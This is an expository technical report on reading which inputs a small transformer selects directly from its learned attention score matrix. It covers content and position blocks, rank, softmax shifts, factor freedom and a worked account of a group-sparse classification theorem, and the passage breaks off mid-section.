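# Reading which inputs a small transformer selects from its learned attention weights

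## Attention scores, blocks and rank

A transformer is a neural network that works on a sequence of vectors, which might represent the words of a sentence or the patches of an image. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Their distinguishing feature is the attention layer, where the computation at one position in the sequence uses information from other positions. Training sets the entries of a few weight matrices in this layer, and for any given input those matrices determine how much each position draws on every other.

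Much research on attention examines what the layer does on particular inputs, but the learned matrices can also be examined directly. In some small transformers trained on tasks with a known solution, such as a classification that depends on only a few input variables, the learned matrix is close to the product of two vectors, one of which points to the inputs that matter. Someone who has this matrix can tell which inputs the network selects without running it. The matrix is easy to misread because many different matrices produce exactly the same attention, and some look far more complicated than others.

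### A single attention head

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the definition that most later work uses. An attention layer holds several heads, which run side by side, each with its own weights. A head multiplies every input vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a key, a query and a value. To compute the output at one position, the head takes the query from that position and forms its dot product with the key from each position. This gives one number per key, the score. The softmax function then turns the scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive weights that sum to one:

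weight on key i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).

The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its attention weight. "Attention Is All You Need" also divides every score by the square root of the key dimension, a constant that the learned weights can absorb.

Write z for the input that supplies the key and z' for the input that supplies the query. With key weights W_K and query weights W_Q, the score is

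(W_K z)ᵀ(W_Q z') = zᵀWz', where W = W_KᵀW_Q.

The score matrix W consists of learned parameters. After training it is the same for every input, and its size depends on the length of the input vectors. The attention pattern is the table of softmax weights that the head produces for one input, so it changes from input to input. Its size depends on the number of positions in the input. Some papers use these names differently. *Transformer Learns Optimal Variable Selection in Group-Sparse Classification* (Zhang, Meng and Cao, 2025) writes the score as zᵀWz' but uses "attention score matrix" for the softmax output, which this report calls the attention pattern.

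The study of the product W owes much to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The paper points out that the attention pattern can be written in a single step, as the softmax of xᵀW_QᵀW_Kx, without referring to keys and queries. Its matrix W_QᵀW_K has the query on the left and is therefore the transpose of W.

Elhage and colleagues also stressed that where a head takes information from, which depends on W, is separable from what it passes on, which depends on the value weights. One could record the attention patterns in one run of a model, hold them fixed in another, and study the value weights alone. The separation limits what a reading of W can establish, because a head may put nearly all its attention on an input and still pass on nothing if the value weights map that input to zero.

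### Content and position

A score can depend on what an input contains and on where it stands. Vaswani and colleagues supplied the second kind of information by adding a position code, a vector that differs from place to place, to each content vector. Theoretical work often stacks the two instead, as Zhang and colleagues do for their small trained classifier: z = (x, p), with the content x on top of the position code p. The score matrix then falls into four blocks, and the score into four terms:

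zᵀWz' = xᵀW₁₁x' + xᵀW₁₂p' + pᵀW₂₁x' + pᵀW₂₂p'.

Each block's name lists the key's part first and the query's part second. The content–content block W₁₁ compares the key's content with the query's content. A head with only this block could let a pronoun attend to names anywhere in the sentence. The content–position block W₁₂ makes the preferred content depend on the query's position. The last position, where a model has to produce its answer, might attend to digits while earlier positions attend to something else. The position–content block W₂₁ makes the preferred position depend on the query's content, so a question mark could attend to the first word of the sentence. The position–position block W₂₂ ignores content. It is enough for a head that always attends to the previous token. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) gives such a head as a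 case where one subspace of the input, the part encoding position, determines the whole attention distribution. For short, "content block" can refer to W₁₁ and "position block" to W₂₂.

The same expansion appears in a full-sized language model. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives each word one vector for content and another for relative position, because the link between two words depends on both. Their example is "deep" and "learning", which are much more strongly connected side by side than in separate sentences. They name the query first, so their "content-to-position" term pairs the query's content with the key's position. Earlier relative-position methods in effect used only the content-to-content and content-to-position terms, and He and colleagues argued for adding position-to-content. They dropped position-to-position, which contributes little once positions are relative.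 A block may therefore be absent because the designers left it out, and its absence is evidence about learning only if training could have filled it.

Stacking matters for the reading. If a model adds position codes to content, the expansion still has four terms, but the same matrix W appears in all of them:

(x + p)ᵀW(x' + p') = xᵀWx' + xᵀWp' + pᵀWx' + pᵀWp'.

There are no blocks to cut out unless content and position happen to occupy separate directions of the input space.

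### Rank and singular vectors

Even one block can be too large to read entry by entry. Elhage and colleagues note that for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a table of all token pairs has about 2.5 billion entries. Reading a matrix this large is feasible because it may have a short description.

The shortest belongs to a matrix of rank one, which is a column vector times a row vector, W = uvᵀ. Put into the score, it gives

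zᵀuvᵀz' = (u·z)(v·z').

The score is now a product of two numbers, one computed from the key input and the other from the query input. All the keys facing a given query share the factor v·z', so their scores differ only through u·z. The vector u therefore determines what the head selects, and v determines which queries select it and how strongly. If v·z' is negative, the query attends most to the keys with the lowest u·z, and if v·z' is zero, it attends to all keys equally. Reversing the signs of both u and v leaves the scores unchanged, so u has to be interpreted together with v.

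The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of such products that add up to it. The singular value decomposition finds a particularly orderly sum:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … , with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

The left singular vectors u₁, u₂, … have length one and are orthogonal to each other, as are the right singular vectors v₁, v₂, …. The singular values σ measure the size of each term, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values. With the key on the left of the score, the left vectors describe keys and the right vectors describe queries. *SVD-Attention* (2026) puts the query on the left, which reverses these roles. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) likens each pair of singular vectors to a key and a lock, since the pair contributes to the score when one token matches the first vector and the other matches the second.

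The rank of W is at most d_h, the head dimension, because the head computes scores from keys and queries of that length. In the model of Vaswani and colleagues, input vectors have 512 entries and d_h is 64, so a 512-by-512 score matrix has rank at most 64. This limit also holds for random weights, so it is not evidence of learning. A matrix is more interesting when it is approximately low-rank, with a few singular values much larger than the rest. Keeping only the r largest terms of the singular value decomposition gives the best rank-r approximation, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared errors over the entries.

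A learned direction counts as the right one when its alignment with the target direction is high. Alignment is the absolute value of the cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by both lengths. The absolute value is needed because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. Alignment is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones, but what counts as high depends on the dimension. Two random directions in 512 dimensions have a cosine of around 0.04, while a cosine of 0.5 is unremarkable in three dimensions. If two singular values are equal, the decomposition determines only the plane spanned by their singular vectors, so the comparison has to be between subspaces. One finds the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, then repeats the search among directions perpendicular to those already used until none remain.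 Two subspaces of equal dimension coincide when all these angles are zero.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) show all of this in a toy model in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. They trained a head on tokens built from 20 features, each a direction in a ten-dimensional space. The target was for the head to attend when the query token contained one chosen feature and the key token contained another. The trained matrix had a single large singular value. Its left singular vector aligned with the chosen query feature, and its right singular vector aligned with the chosen key feature. The left vector corresponds to the query because Franco and colleagues also write the query first.

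### Three positions, and the shift that softmax ignores

Suppose an input has three positions with one-hot codes, (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), and suppose every block except the position block is zero. The entry in row i and column j of the position block is then simply the score of the key at position i for the query at position j. Let the block be:

| | query at 1 | query at 2 | query at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
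| key at 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| key at 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| key at 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Softmax normalizes each column. Every query has the scores 0, 4, 0, so position 2 receives exp(4)/(exp(4) + 2) = 54.6/56.6, or about 96.5% of the attention, and the other two positions share the rest. The block has rank one, with u = (0,1,0) and v = (4,4,4), so the head selects position 2 equally for all three queries. If v were (4,0,−4), the rank and u would be the same, but the query at position 3 would give position 2 only 0.9% of its attention.

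Adding (1,2,3) to every row of the table gives the rows (1,2,3), (5,6,7) and (1,2,3). The second is not a multiple of the first, so the rank is 2. Each column holds the scores for one query, and all the scores in a column have risen by the same amount: 1 for the first query, 2 for the second and 3 for the third. The factors exp(1), exp(2) and exp(3) therefore cancel between the numerator and denominator of the softmax, and the attention pattern does not change.

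The softmax shift adds the same constant to every score for a query. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) includes a proof that this is the only change in the scores that leaves the attention weights unchanged. The ratio of two weights is exp(sᵢ − sⱼ), so the weights determine the differences between scores for the same query, but not the scores themselves. A score of 5 for one query therefore cannot be compared with a score of 3 for another, a difficulty that Elhage and colleagues raise about their own tables of scores.

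The shift can mislead a reader about the selected position as well as the rank. The shifted block's singular values are about 11.7 and 1.2, so a reader might well treat it as approximately rank-one and look at the first left singular vector. That vector is roughly (0.31, 0.90, 0.31), about 26 degrees away from the position that the head selects. A shift of ten or a hundred times (1,2,3) would leave the attention pattern unchanged but push the vector further towards (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), which weights all positions equally.

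Subtracting each column's mean before computing the rank solves this problem. Both versions of the block then become the same matrix, with every column equal to (−4/3, 8/3, −4/3), and the rank is one again. Centring the target in the same way gives (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3), whose alignment with the learned vector is exactly 1. The uncentred target (0,1,0) would give 0.82, which would wrongly look like a mismatch. If the position codes are not one-hot, one first computes the table of scores between all pairs of positions and then centres its columns. In the position–content block, one can likewise add the same row for every key position without changing the attention weights. The blocks that compare key content allow such a shift if the tokens are one-hot, but not if the content vectors vary freely in all directions.

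Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, applies this centring to attention scores from language models run on actual text. A query vector with a large norm can have high dot products with all the keys, relevant or not, and centring removes this baseline, which would otherwise distort the scores. Lee puts queries in rows, so centring subtracts the row means. In a model where each position attends only to earlier ones, the mean may be over the visible keys or all keys, since the two versions differ by a constant for each query. Lee bounds the rank of the centred scores by d_h + 1. The tighter bound d_h also holds, because centring multiplies the scores by a fixed matrix, which cannot raise the rank.

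The centred scores on a text can have a very different rank from the learned score matrix. Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, measured both in five language models, using 256-token passages from five books. Lee counted the singular components needed to reach 90% of the variance, defined as the sum of squared singular values. For the median head of GPT-2, the learned matrix needed 49 of 64 components and the centred scores needed 2. Across all five models, the ranges were 38 to 75 for the learned matrix and 2 to 11 for the scores. Lee attributes the gap to the inputs, which occupy few directions on any one text. Low-rank scores on a sample of inputs are therefore poor evidence of a low-rank score matrix, and attention itself does not push the learned matrix towards low rank. If a small model's matrix is nearly rank one, the explanation has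 to come from its task and training.

The same measurements show that capturing a high share of the variance does not guarantee that a truncated matrix selects the same inputs. Twenty components captured 96 to 99% of the variance in the median head, but the total change in the attention weights was still 0.18 to 0.29 for a typical query and 0.52 to 0.84 for the worst query, out of a maximum of 2. Lee proves that this total is at most δ if no score for the query is off by more than δ.

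### Why one reads the product

A head stores W_K and W_Q separately, but the scores do not determine them. If G is any invertible d_h-by-d_h matrix, replacing W_Q by GW_Q and W_K by (G⁻¹)ᵀW_K changes the product to W_KᵀG⁻¹GW_Q, which equals W, so every score on every input stays the same. *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) gives this factor freedom as a reason to pass from the separate factors to score matrices before asking which weights a network's function determines.

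The three-position example shows that the factors can be misleading. A head of dimension two could store the original block with key rows (−5, 4, −2) and (5, −3, 2), and with (4, 4, 4) for both query rows. These key weights don't single out position 2, and their largest entries in absolute value are at position 1. But the key rows sum to (0, 1, 0), and the query weights multiply that sum by four, so every row of scores is (0, 4, 0). The product is exactly the original block, which selects position 2.

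Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested how factor freedom affects the common practice of ranking attention heads by the size of their weight gradients. Multiplying a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c leaves every prediction unchanged, but divides the query gradients by c and multiplies the key gradients by c. In 66 comparisons on language classification models, the top three heads before and after such a rescaling typically had only one head in common. Kim also took two rescaled copies of one sentiment classifier, which made identical predictions, and removed the 22 heads ranked least important in each. The two selections differed in four heads, and accuracy was 50.92% for one copy and 94.84% for the other. Kim's remedies included bringing the paired weights to equal scale before measuring anything.

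Many recent language models lack the full freedom to choose G because they use rotary position codes, which rotate keys and queries by an angle that depends on position. The rotation sits between the two factors, so only matrices G that commute with it leave the scores unchanged. Rescaling by a number always leaves them unchanged, as Kim notes, but a general change of basis does not. Such a head also has a separate product for each distance between key and query, rather than a single score matrix.

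## One relevant group: a case with a full proof

Zhang and colleagues studied a one-layer classifier with fixed position codes, which has a single score matrix, and proved what gradient descent puts into each block of that matrix. Their task comes from statistics, where it is called group sparsity. The input variables fall into groups, and the label depends on only one group. The correct selection is therefore known in advance, so we can check the trained weights against it.

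### The task and the network

An input has dD variables, arranged in D groups of d. Write xⱼ for the vector of variables in group j. All the variables are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation σₓ. One group, number j\*, sets the label:

y = sign(v\*·x_j\*),

where v\* is a fixed vector of length one. The other D − 1 groups are pure noise. A learner has to find out which group matters and also which direction within the group matters.

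Each group occupies one position in the sequence. Its position code pⱼ has D entries, and the k-th entry is sin(jkπ/(D+1)). These codes are orthogonal, and each has squared length (D+1)/2. The network receives the stacked vectors zⱼ = (xⱼ, pⱼ), so the score matrix has the four blocks described in the previous section.

The network is a single attention head with a simplified output. A value vector v takes the place of the value weights, and the head adds up its outputs over all queries:

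f = Σⱼ Σₖ Sₖⱼ (v·zₖ).

Here Sₖⱼ is the attention that the query at position j gives to the key at position k, and the sign of f is the predicted label. Both W and v start at zero. Gradient descent then updates them together, with the same learning rate η, to reduce the population loss, which is the average of log(1 + exp(−yf)) over the data distribution.

Zhang and colleagues train W directly instead of training separate key and query weights. This removes the factor freedom and the limit that a small head dimension would put on the rank, so if the trained W has low rank, training produced it. Merging the weights also makes it possible to start training from zero. With separate factors, the gradient of each factor is multiplied by the other, so if both started at zero, they would stay there. The theorem applies to the merged version, and a head with separate factors would follow a different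 path during training even if it reached a similar solution.

### The theorem

The result is asymptotic in the number of groups. Θ(D) stands for a quantity that lies between two constant multiples of D once D is large, and O(D) for one with only the upper limit. Choose a target loss ε. The theorem assumes that D is much larger than the square of log(1/ε), that d grows no faster than some power of D, and that σₓ and η are constants, with σₓ at most 1/3. The number of training steps is of the order of D³ or 1/(D³ε³), whichever is larger. At the end of training:

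- On a new input, with probability at least 1 − exp(−Θ(√D)), every query puts at least 1 − exp(−Θ(D)) of its attention on group j\*.
- The position part of v is exactly zero. The content part, rescaled to length one, is within εD·exp(−Θ(√D)) of v\*.
- The loss is at most the smaller of ε and 1/D², and at least a constant fraction of that.

The condition linking D to ε is needed because small errors accumulate. Each step can add an error of order exp(−c√D) to the weights, for some constant c, so the number of steps has to stay well below exp(c√D). The formula for the number of steps also contains a slip. The appendix shows the value vector growing like (t/D)^(1/3) after t steps, which would make the second term 1/(D²ε³). This changes how long it takes to reach a very small loss, but not the form of the weights.

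### The trained score matrix

A lemma behind the theorem describes W itself:

W₁₂ = 0 and W₂₁ = 0,

W₁₁ = β₁ v\*v\*ᵀ + error, with |β₁| ≤ O(√D),

W₂₂ = β₂ (Σ_{j≠j\*} (p_j\* − pⱼ)) (Σⱼ pⱼ)ᵀ + error, with β₂ = Θ(1/D²).

Both errors have spectral norm at most exp(−Θ(√D)), where the spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value.

Content and position do not interact in the scores, because the mixed blocks vanish. The content block is close to a rank-one matrix whose left and right vectors are both the label direction v\*. The position block is also close to rank one. Its left vector has a larger dot product with the relevant group's code than with any other code, and its right vector is the sum of all the codes. Since the codes are orthogonal and equally long, that sum has the same dot product with each of them, so the selection is the same for every query position.

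The coefficient β₂ is positive and has matching upper and lower bounds, but β₁ has only an upper bound on its absolute value, so it could be positive, negative or close to zero.

### Why the blocks take this form

Most of this structure follows from symmetries of the data. Replacing every input X by −X and every label y by −y leaves the data distribution unchanged, because the Gaussian is symmetric around zero and the rule y = sign(v\*·x_j\*) still holds. If the mixed blocks and the position part of v are all zero at some point in training, attention is unchanged too. The content scores multiply two content vectors, so the sign changes cancel, and the position scores contain no content. The output f changes sign along with y, so yf also stays the same.

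The last step is to count the factors in each gradient that change sign. If the count is odd, the contributions of the input and its mirror image cancel, so the average is zero.

| Gradient of | Factors that change sign | Average |
|---|---|---|
| content part of v | y, content | can be nonzero |
| position part of v | y | zero |
| content block W₁₁ | y, v·x, key content, query content | can be nonzero |
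| mixed block W₁₂ | y, v·x, key content | zero |
| mixed block W₂₁ | y, v·x, query content | zero |
| position block W₂₂ | y, v·x | can be nonzero |

The three parts with an odd count start at zero, and no step moves them away from it. They are exactly zero throughout training.

A threshold in the labelling rule would break this symmetry. If y were the sign of v\*·x_j\* + 1, positive labels would be more common, and the position part of v could supply the constant, because the code of the selected group is the same for every input. Variables with a nonzero mean or a skewed distribution would also break the symmetry. So does any ordinary finite sample, because it almost never contains the mirror image of an input. Adding a copy of each example to the training set, with input and label both negated, would restore the exact zeros.

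Another symmetry concerns directions within a group. Rotate all the groups in the same way, with a rotation or reflection that leaves v\* in place. Neither the labels nor the distribution change. The content part of v has to be unchanged by all these rotations, which forces it to be a multiple of v\*. (This makes the value vector's direction exactly right under the population loss. Zhang and colleagues use a different argument for the later steps, and so their theorem allows a small error.) The content block has to have the form

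W₁₁ = a v\*v\*ᵀ + b(I − v\*v\*ᵀ).

Symmetry alone allows the second term, which would make the block full-rank, but the term is absent after the second training step. Attention is still uniform when the gradient for that step is computed, so the contribution to b depends on the correlation between one group's deviation from the average of all groups and the sum of all groups. That correlation is zero when the groups are independent and have equal variance. Later steps can add only an exponentially small amount to b.

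The rotation symmetry requires the variables in a group to be uncorrelated and have equal variances, but neighbouring pixels in an image are correlated. If the relevant group has covariance matrix C, the first gradient step moves the value vector along Cv\* instead of v\*, and this distortion carries over to the content block. A label that depended on two directions within the group would also break the symmetry, because some rotations fix one of the directions and move the other.

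The argument for the position block also requires the irrelevant groups to be interchangeable. Swapping two of them does not change the task, so the second step treats all their positions the same way. If one of them were a noisy copy of the relevant group, it would help predict the label, and its code would enter the left vector with its own weight.

### Two gradient steps

The proof also shows when the structure forms. At the start W is zero, so attention is uniform and the network amounts to a linear classifier on the sum of all the groups. The first step leaves W at zero, because the gradient of W has v as a factor and v is still zero. The same step moves v to ησₓ/√(2π) times v\*, a small positive multiple.

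In the second step the scores begin to change. Raising the score of one key moves attention towards it and away from the others. On average this helps if the key is the relevant group, whose contribution v·x_j\* agrees in sign with the label, and it does not help for any other key. Since attention is still uniform, every query gives the same gradient. The position block after this step is exactly

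W₂₂ = β₂ (D p_j\* − c) cᵀ, where c = p₁ + … + p_D.

This is the lemma's formula without the error term, since the sum of the differences p_j\* − pⱼ over the other groups is D p_j\* − c.

For large D, this one step separates the relevant group's score from the others by an amount of order D, and nearly all the attention moves to that group. W hardly changes after that, because each term in its gradient contains the product of two different attention weights for the same query, and every such product is tiny when one weight is close to one. In the proof, then, the score matrix takes its final form in a single gradient step, and thousands of later steps lengthen the value vector.

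When D is large, the noise from the irrelevant groups under uniform attention outweighs the signal, and the second step overshoots, leaving the value vector v pointing away from v\* with a length of order √D. In the third step, with attention now on the correct group, v turns back toward v\* and reaches a length of order D. For one step, then, the network selects the correct group but reads it with the wrong sign, which illustrates how little one can infer about the value weights from the score matrix.

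### Six groups, worked through

Take D = 6, let group 2 be the relevant one, and set β₂ = 0.1. Each code has squared length (6+1)/2 = 3.5. The position score of key k for query j is

β₂ ((6p₂ − c)·pₖ)(c·pⱼ).

The last factor is 3.5 for every query. The middle factor is 5 × 3.5 for the relevant key and −3.5 for each of the others. The relevant key therefore has score 0.1 × 17.5 × 3.5 = 6.125, and the other five have −0.1 × 3.5 × 3.5 = −1.225. The gap is 7.35. Ignoring content, softmax gives group 2

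exp(7.35)/(exp(7.35) + 5) ≈ 1556/1561,

or about 99.7% of the attention, whatever the query.

The part −c in the left vector plays no role in this. It contributes the matrix −β₂ccᵀ, a softmax shift that adds −1.225 to the score of every key for every query. The shift is there because differentiating through softmax gives gradients with respect to the scores that sum to zero over all the keys for each query. Gradient descent from zero therefore produces a position table whose columns are already centred.

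As in the three-position example, the target needs centring before one measures alignment. Without centring, the left vector's alignment with p₂ is √(5/6), or about 0.91, instead of 1. For D groups the uncentred value is √((D−1)/D), which approaches 1 as D grows.

The sine codes create a bigger difficulty for anyone who looks at the raw block. The left vector 6p₂ − c has the entries

(0.31, 5.85, 1.35, −2.60, −6.33, −4.69),

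and the largest of these in absolute value is the fifth. It has nothing to do with group 5. The coordinates of a sine code are frequencies, not positions, and only the table of scores between codes shows which position the head selects.

### A content block that does not select

The content block looks, if anything, more convincing than the position block. It is nearly rank one, its vectors match the true label direction, and it is part of the matrix that controls attention. A reader could easily conclude that the head finds the relevant group by its content.

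The content block cannot select the relevant group, because the groups all have the same distribution. An irrelevant group is just as likely as the relevant one to have a large projection on v\*. A head with only the content block would attend most to different groups on different inputs, by chance. Group j\* would get exactly 1/D of the attention, averaged over inputs and queries. Deleting the content block from the trained matrix, however, leaves the selection intact.

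The size of the blocks does not reveal this either. The position block has spectral norm β₂D(D+1)√(D−1)/2, which is of order √D when β₂ is of order 1/D². The content block's norm is |β₁|, which may also be of order √D. But the scores are of different orders. A content score is

β₁ (v\*·xₖ)(v\*·xⱼ),

and both projections have standard deviation σₓ, a constant, so a typical content score is of order √D at most. The gap in the position scores is β₂D(D+1)²/4, which is of order D.

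In the example with six groups, the position block has spectral norm 4.7. If β₁ is also 4.7 and σₓ is 0.25, the value in Zhang and colleagues' first experiments, a content score has a typical size of 4.7 × 0.25², or 0.29. The position gap is 7.35, which is 25 times as large even though the norms are equal.

A fair comparison has to weight each block by the size of its inputs. For the content block, this means multiplying on both sides by the square root of the content covariance, which here is the same as multiplying the block by σₓ². For the position block, it means computing the table of scores between the actual codes. The resulting spectral norms are 0.29 for content and 16.4 for position.

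The softmax weights depend on unusual scores as well as typical ones. If an input has projections of order D^(1/4), its content scores can reach order D and become comparable to the position scores. The probability of such a large Gaussian value is of order exp(−Θ(√D)), apart from smaller factors, and this is the source of the theorem's failure probability.

### The experiments

Zhang and colleagues trained the network on two small synthetic data sets. One had 500 samples (400 according to a figure caption) with d = 4 and D = 6, and the other had 200 samples with d = 2 and D = 4. In both, σₓ was 0.25, group 2 was the relevant group, the learning rate was 0.5, and training ran for 400 iterations.

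The loss fell towards zero. The cosine between the content part of the value vector and v\* rose quickly to near 1 and stayed there. The position part of the value vector was small compared with the content part, though with a finite sample there is no reason for it to be exactly zero. In heatmaps of the attention pattern averaged over all samples, only the second row was bright, so queries at every position attended mostly to group 2.

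A larger run used 10,000 samples with d = D = 100 and stochastic gradient descent in batches of 64. Attention concentrated on row 30 when group 30 was relevant, and on row 70 when group 70 was relevant.

These plots support the theorem's statements about attention and the value vector. They do not test the lemma about W, because none of them shows a block of the score matrix. Very different matrices can produce the same bright row, so a heatmap cannot show that the mixed blocks are small, that the position block is nearly rank one, or how large β₁ is.

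The proof also does not cover the small experiments, because it relies on attention being concentrated after two steps. With D = 6, η = 0.5 and σₓ = 0.25, the formula for the second step gives a score gap of about 0.005, which leaves attention almost perfectly uniform. The concentration in the heatmap must have built up over many later steps. It is plausible that the position block still ends up close to rank one, since each step adds nearly the same rank-one matrix while attention stays nearly uniform. Plotting the singular values of W₂₂ would be an easy way to check this.

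In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues used real images from CIFAR-10. They placed each of 500 frog pictures and 500 aeroplane pictures in one cell of a 7-by-7 grid and filled the other 48 cells with Gaussian noise. The picture was always in the first cell in one version and always in the 25th in the other. In both versions, the average attention settled on the picture's cell, and the network classified unseen images well.

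The heatmap is harder to interpret here than in the Gaussian task. A photograph does not look like Gaussian noise, so the content block could help find the right cell, and the bright row may be due to content, position, or both. The score matrix would help separate the two effects, once each block is weighted by its inputs. One could also move the picture to a different cell at test time and see whether the attention follows it.

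### Reusing the matrix on a new task

A score matrix that selects the relevant group should be useful for other tasks that depend on the same group. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound for this case. The new data may come from any distribution with independent variables whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. The relevant group must be the same as before, and some direction within it, possibly a new one, must separate the two classes with a margin γ. Fine-tuning starts from the trained W and a zero value vector v, uses each of n examples once, and updates both W and v with a small learning rate.

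The resulting error rate, averaged over the course of fine-tuning, is at most of order

(d + D) log²n / (γ²n),

plus a term of order log(1/δ)/n, where δ is an allowed probability of failure. The guarantee also fails with an additional probability of up to n·exp(−Θ(√D)). With a constant margin and leaving out logarithms, reaching an error of ε takes about (d + D)/ε examples. For linear logistic regression on all the variables, Zhang and colleagues cite a classical lower bound of order dD/ε. With 100 groups of 100 variables, d + D is 200 and dD is 10,000.

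The saving comes from the size of the vector that reaches the value weights. Once attention has settled on the relevant group, the value weights receive only that group and its position code, with a squared length of order d + D, while a linear classifier on the full input receives all dD variables.

The comparison somewhat favors the transformer, which has learned the relevant group from earlier training on unlimited data, while logistic regression starts without that knowledge. Someone who had read the position block could give logistic regression the same advantage by passing it only the d variables of the selected group. The bound is therefore better evidence that the selection can be reused than that the transformer learns more efficiently.

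In the proof, W barely changes during fine-tuning, so its content block keeps the old label direction even if the new task has a different one. Only the value vector learns the new direction. The content block would then be a wrong guide to what the fine-tuned network detects within the group, but the position block would still correctly identify the group. The mixed blocks stay exponentially small, though they are no longer guaranteed to be exactly zero because the new data may lack the mirror symmetry.

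Zhang and colleagues tested transfer on two Gaussian data sets of 400 samples, each with a new label direction, and measured accuracy on 1,000 test samples. Accuracy oscillated early in training and then rose to 1. They attribute the oscillation to the value vector changing direction, which fits the separate role the proof gives the value vector.

### Earlier proofs

*Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (Jelassi, Sander and Li, 2022), part of a line of work on what small attention layers provably learn, studies a classifier for images cut into patches. The patches fall into fixed sets. In each image, all the patches of one set carry a feature whose sign is the label, while patches elsewhere carry the feature with random signs or not at all. The network has to learn which patches belong together, because the informative set changes from image to image and learning one place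 to look is not enough.

Their model computes attention from position codes alone, which is equivalent to keeping only the position block. They proved that gradient descent produces what they call patch association, in which each patch's code is most similar to the codes of the other patches in its set. Zhang and colleagues point out that the proof simplifies the problem by treating the attention scores themselves as trainable parameters and by starting the value vector in the correct direction.

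A negative result in the same paper matters more for reading weights. Jelassi and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer can classify these images almost perfectly even though, for every patch, the most similar position codes all belong to patches outside its set. High accuracy therefore does not imply that the position codes reflect the task's structure. Any such guarantee has to come from the training process and the data. Jelassi and colleagues also trained a one-layer vision transformer on purely Gaussian patches, with labels from a small convolutional network. It reached a low test error, but its position codes did not show the sets that the labelling function used.

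Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot*, came closer to the later set-up. They merged the key and query weights into one matrix, stacked content on position codes, and trained all the weights together on a population loss, in their case the squared error. The network receives T Gaussian vectors and a list of q positions, and must output the average of the vectors at those positions. They proved that gradient descent learns this task with a width of order d + q log T. A fully connected network, however deep, needs at least order Td neurons in its first layer to approximate the task.

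The relevant positions in this task change with every input, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is more general than their single fixed group. They object, however, that the query already encodes which positions to select. With one-hot codes, for example, Wang and colleagues build the query's position code by summing the codes of those positions. The position block then has to compare each key's code with the codes in the query, so a fixed vector pointing to one position would not be enough.

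## Pooling, graphs and token selection: sparse does not mean low-rank

In the group-sparse classifier of Zhang, Meng and Cao, only one group in D matters, and the position block ends up close to rank one. Every query in that task also needs the same group, which could explain the low rank as well as sparsity could. Other tasks can be just as sparse while different queries need different inputs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, proved what a one-layer network learns in both situations. By their formula, the trained score matrix has rank one for some sparse tasks and nearly full rank for others.

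### The teachers

In this kind of study, a teacher is a fixed function that supplies the training targets, and a student is a network that learns to imitate it. The teachers here have the form

f\*(X) = σ(V\*XS\*).

The D columns of X are the input vectors, one per position. Each column of S\* corresponds to one query and has K entries equal to 1/K and zeros elsewhere, so the columns of XS\* are the averages of the K inputs needed for each query. Multiplying by V\* takes the dot product of each average with M fixed vectors, and σ is then applied to each resulting number separately. σ is the identity, the ReLU function (which replaces negative numbers with zero) or the leaky ReLU (which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant).

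Several familiar models fit this form. In a convolutional layer with average pooling, the vectors in V\* are image filters, and each patch's query averages over its pool of K patches. In a graph convolution on a regular graph, where all nodes have equally many neighbours, each node averages over itself and its K − 1 neighbours. In token selection, all queries average over the same K tokens, which are fixed across inputs, whereas in the task of Wang and colleagues each input came with its own set. A group-sparse linear predictor is the case K = 1 with a single vector in V\*. It is a regression version of the earlier classifier.

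### Attention from positions alone

The student is

σ(W_V X softmax(PᵀWP/√D)),

where softmax acts on each column. The columns of P are the position codes, which are orthogonal and have length one, and W is the position block. The content block and the mixed blocks are missing, and so is the part of the value weights that would act on position codes. In this "position-only" attention, the attention pattern is the same for every input.

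Leaving blocks out by design needs justification. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also trained the full model on a teacher of this form until the loss converged, and plotted the weights. Only the position block and the content part of the value matrix had changed noticeably. If σ is the identity, the sign symmetry from the previous section explains part of this result. Under the population loss, and starting from zero, it keeps the mixed blocks and the position part of the value weights at exactly zero, but it allows a nonzero content block. The symmetry fails for ReLU, because reversing the inputs does not reverse the outputs, so for ReLU the plot is the only justification.

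Position-only attention moderately lowers accuracy on natural images. Jelassi and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and reached 68.9% test accuracy with position-only attention and 71.9% with ordinary attention.

Position-only attention is unsuitable for tasks like the one in *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (2024), where the output depends on one token whose position changes from input to input. The same paper criticizes the model of Jelassi and colleagues, which trains its attention scores directly, as radically different from ordinary attention. That criticism also applies here, because the student in effect learns a D-by-D table of scores. Since P is orthogonal, gradient descent on W changes the table PᵀWP exactly as gradient descent on the table itself would. *Positional Attention* (2024)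 proves that position-only attention can still produce any softmax pattern if the codes have as many dimensions as there are positions and form an invertible matrix.

### Two matrices described by three numbers

Training minimizes the average squared error on standard Gaussian inputs, with zero-mean noise added to the targets. Both W and W_V start at zero. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues prove that throughout training

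W_V = C₁V\*,

W = C₂ Σ_selected pₖp_qᵀ − C₃ Σ_unselected pₖp_qᵀ.

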